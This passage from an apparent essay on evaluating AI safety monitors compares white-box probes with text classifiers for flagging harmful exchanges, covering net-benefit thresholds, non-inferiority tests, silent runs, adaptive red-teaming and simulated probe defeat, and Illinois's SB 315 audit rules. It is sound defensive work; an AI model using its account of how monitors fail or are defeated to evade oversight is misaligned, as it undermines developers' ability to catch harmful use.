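where $\pi$ is the prevalence and $w$ is the harm of a false flag as a fraction of the benefit of a catch. At a prevalence of 0.01% and a weight of 1/100, the right-hand side is about 100, so each extra percentage point of TPR may cost at most 0.01 points of FPR. The invented Monitor C gains 8 points of TPR for 0.3 points of FPR, a ratio of 27. A developer who had written the condition down would have rejected C at these thresholds without further argument.

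The text classifier should have the same training examples, number of tuning attempts and engineering time as the probe. In the earlier cost example, the probe took $500,000 to develop, so it should be compared with the text classifier after another $500,000 of work, since that is the developer's real alternative. If that work closes the gap, the developer has an improved classifier that it won't have to retrain for each new model.

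**The final test data should not influence any choice about the monitors.** The developer should fit the monitors on one set of exchanges, choose layers, prompts, weights and thresholds on a second, and test the finished monitors once on a third. The third set should come from a later period and include attack methods absent from the other two. Khan and colleagues likewise say that external validation should test a model with its original coefficients on a different but relevant population. If the developer changes a monitor after seeing the result, the new version needs a new test set.

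An evaluation report should give results at the threshold that will be used in deployment. It should include each monitor's TPR at the operating FPR, the reclassification table with harmful and harmless exchanges in separate rows, and the increment in net benefit with a confidence interval, along with the assumed prevalence and weight. It can omit the summed NRI, which Pepe and colleagues found to be significantly positive for useless markers in most of their 2013 simulations.

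**The evidence should include a silent run on live traffic.** The combined monitor scores every exchange and records what it would have flagged, but only the baseline acts. Reviewers then read the exchanges on which the two disagree and a weighted sample of those that neither flagged. Phase 4 studies of cancer markers can't count the cases they miss, so Pepe and colleagues use a detection rate, the share of everyone screened who tests positive and has the disease. Dividing one monitor's detection rate by the other's gives the ratio of their TPRs, however many harmful exchanges both missed. Monitor B detects 80 harmful exchanges per million and Monitor A detects 70, so B's TPR is 1.14 times A's.

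A silent run can't show how users will respond to the new flags. A randomised rollout could, and it can measure the burden of false flags through appeals, abandoned sessions and cancelled accounts. But the harms that matter most are too rare for a rollout to show whether the monitor reduces them. Even for cancer deaths, Pepe and colleagues calculate that a study must record about 650 deaths to detect a 20% reduction.

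**The evidence should include tests against people who adapt their attacks.** Red-teamers should get at least the feedback that real users would get, and should spend equal time on the baseline and the combined monitor. At the rates seen in Anthropic's red-teaming, complete breaks are so rare that comparing the two systems would take nearly eight million attempts against each. Counting partial breaks, such as a detailed answer to one forbidden question, makes the test more practical. If partial breaks are a hundred times as common and differ between the systems in the same proportion, about 80,000 attempts against each system would be enough.

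The developer can also simulate a defeated probe without any attackers, by giving every harmful test exchange the probe score of a typical harmless one and counting how many the combined monitor still catches. If it catches fewer than the text classifier alone, then before deployment the developer should change how the monitor combines the two scores.

Approval should expire when the monitored model, the text classifier or the threshold changes. Between tests, the developer can keep logging both verdicts and track the number of flags. Monitor B should raise about 900 false flags per million exchanges, and chance alone would rarely move that count below 810 or above 990. A count outside this range probably means the traffic or the monitor has changed. The developer should withdraw an add-on if new data put even the upper limit of its increment below the break-even point.

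### A replacement must not lose too much

Pepe and colleagues distinguish superiority studies, which test whether one screening test is better than another, from equivalence studies, which test whether two are close enough. A probe that replaces a text classifier because it uses less compute needs a non-inferiority test, which is a one-sided equivalence test. The developer states the largest acceptable loss of true positive rate, called the margin, and deploys the probe only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss.

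The margin should depend on how much money the replacement saves. In the earlier cost example, a text classifier costs $2,500 per million exchanges and a probe's computation costs $10, so switching to the probe saves $2,490. If each catch is worth $100, that saving offsets the loss of about 25 catches. With 100 harmful exchanges per million, the break-even margin is therefore about 25 percentage points. If a catch is worth $1,000, it is about 2.5 points. A developer who chooses a margin of 5 points is valuing a catch at about $500.

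When both monitors score the same harmful exchanges at the same FPR, and their true TPRs are equal, the number of harmful exchanges needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,\psi}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the margin and $\psi$ is the share of harmful exchanges on which the monitors disagree. $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of success. If the monitors disagree on 20% of harmful exchanges and the margin is 5 points, the developer needs 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.0025, or 628 harmful exchanges.

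If the probe is really slightly worse, the distance left to the margin shrinks and the test needs more data.

| Margin | Harmful exchanges needed, equal TPRs | Harmful exchanges needed, probe 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 157 | 194 |
| 5 points | 628 | 981 |
| 2 points | 3,925 | 15,690 |

A small study can't show that a probe is good enough to replace a text classifier. If the two catch the same number of harmful exchanges in a sample of 100 but disagree on 20, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their catch rates runs from about −9 to +9 percentage points. The study would report "no significant difference", yet the probe could miss about 9 more of every 100 harmful exchanges than the classifier does.

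The formula also assumes that the exchanges are independent. If the 628 consist of groups of ten, each rewording a single attack, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs 5.5 times as many exchanges, or about 3,450. Collecting more kinds of attack is a better use of effort than adding more rewordings.

Repeated replacements can gradually erode performance, a problem trial statisticians call biocreep. If each new probe is allowed to be 5 percentage points worse than the last, five replacements could lower the true positive rate from 70% to 45% even though every probe passes its test. Each new probe should therefore also be compared with the original text classifier.

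### Triage and add-on probes

A triage probe has to forward nearly every harmful exchange that the text classifier would have flagged. Suppose the developer requires it to forward 99% of them. If the probe forwards every one of 299 such exchanges in a test, the developer can be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. If it misses one, the developer needs a test of 473 exchanges, with no other misses, to be equally confident.

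After deployment, the developer can send a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe clears to the text classifier. With the costs used earlier for a cascade, this adds about 0.24% to the cost of running the model, on top of the cascade's 1.5%. In a billion exchanges, a probe that meets the 99% standard would miss about 700 harmful exchanges that the text classifier would have flagged, and the sample would reveal about seven of them. If attackers found a way past the probe and it began to miss 20% of such exchanges, the sample would reveal about 140. The check would find too few misses to measure a low miss rate, but enough to detect a large increase.

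For an add-on, the lower limit of the interval for the increase in net benefit should exceed the break-even point. Monitor B fails this test for the larger developer in the cost example. The probe costs that developer $510 per million exchanges, including development, so if each net catch is worth $100, it has to add 5.1 net catches per million to break even. The estimate is 11, but the lower limit is 3. If the true increase is 11, the developer would need about four million exchanges, 400 of them harmful, to have an 80% chance of passing. Reviewers would have to read only the 2,900 or so exchanges on which the two monitors disagree.

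### How strict to be

Requirements like these would delay monitors that might be useful. A probe needs almost no computation, and the harm it might prevent can be severe. If Monitor B really adds 11 net catches per million exchanges, a developer with a billion exchanges a year loses about 900 net catches for every month of further testing. For the rarest harms, such as help with biological weapons, there may never be enough real examples for a monitor to pass a test that needs hundreds.

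Decision theory also gives some support to a lighter standard. A developer who wants the best average result should deploy whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, even if part of the interval falls below it. Based on sampling error alone, there is only about an 8% chance that Monitor B's increment is below its break-even point. By that reasoning, the developer should deploy B and learn more from using it.

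But sampling error is often the smaller worry. The 8% does not account for the chance that the text classifier was poorly tuned or that the attacks in the test set were aimed at another defence. These faults usually favour the new monitor, and a larger sample of the same data would not reveal them. A fair baseline and an adaptive test therefore matter more than narrow intervals, and a developer short of time should accept wider intervals before giving up either one.

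A probe that costs almost nothing to run can still do harm. Each wrongful flag interrupts a legitimate user, and a developer who approves ten monitors because each adds only 0.05 percentage points to the refusal rate may end up refusing close to 0.5% of harmless requests. Engineers who maintain a useless probe also have less time to improve the text classifier. Most seriously, a company that wrongly believes it has two independent defences may release a more capable model or loosen its other safeguards. Cheap tests can also fail to help in medicine. Petroaie and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials which found that general health checks, which offer many tests to healthy adults, had little or no effect on deaths.

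A sensible compromise is to require more evidence where more could go wrong. *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (Jain, Goto and colleagues, 2025) calls for evaluation proportionate to risk in health care AI. An add-on probe that only sends exchanges to a reviewer can start early, with a fixed deadline for showing that adding it improves monitoring. One that blocks answers should first complete a silent run, without blocking anything. A replacement or triage probe should meet the full standard before it goes live, because it removes protection that users and the public already have. An emergency, such as a dangerous new jailbreak, could justify deploying an add-on immediately, but it is a poor reason to switch off a working classifier.

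### What laws and system cards ask

Lawmakers have begun to ask whether safeguards work, as in Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from January 2028 large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they review their safeguards before deployment and how they use third parties to assess the safeguards' effectiveness. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, refers to the "adequacy of mitigations" as part of the decision to deploy.

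The law also requires an annual independent audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes it as an examination of risks and mitigations, with a published summary. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes a narrower audit, which checks whether a developer has complied with its own framework but not whether the safeguards are adequate. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, laws in California and New York also require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess mitigations, but developers define this commitment themselves.

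None of these provisions requires developers to show what a new safeguard adds to the existing ones. A developer could satisfy them by testing its whole system, and a strong text classifier with a useless probe attached could pass that test. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 likewise gives only a combined result for its cyber safeguards. An auditor could find out what each monitor adds by asking the developer to repeat the test with each one switched off in turn.

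Developers can require a white-box monitor to show an improvement over a black-box classifier without waiting for a new law. If the Illinois audit checks a company's compliance with its own framework, writing this requirement into the framework gives the auditor something definite to check.
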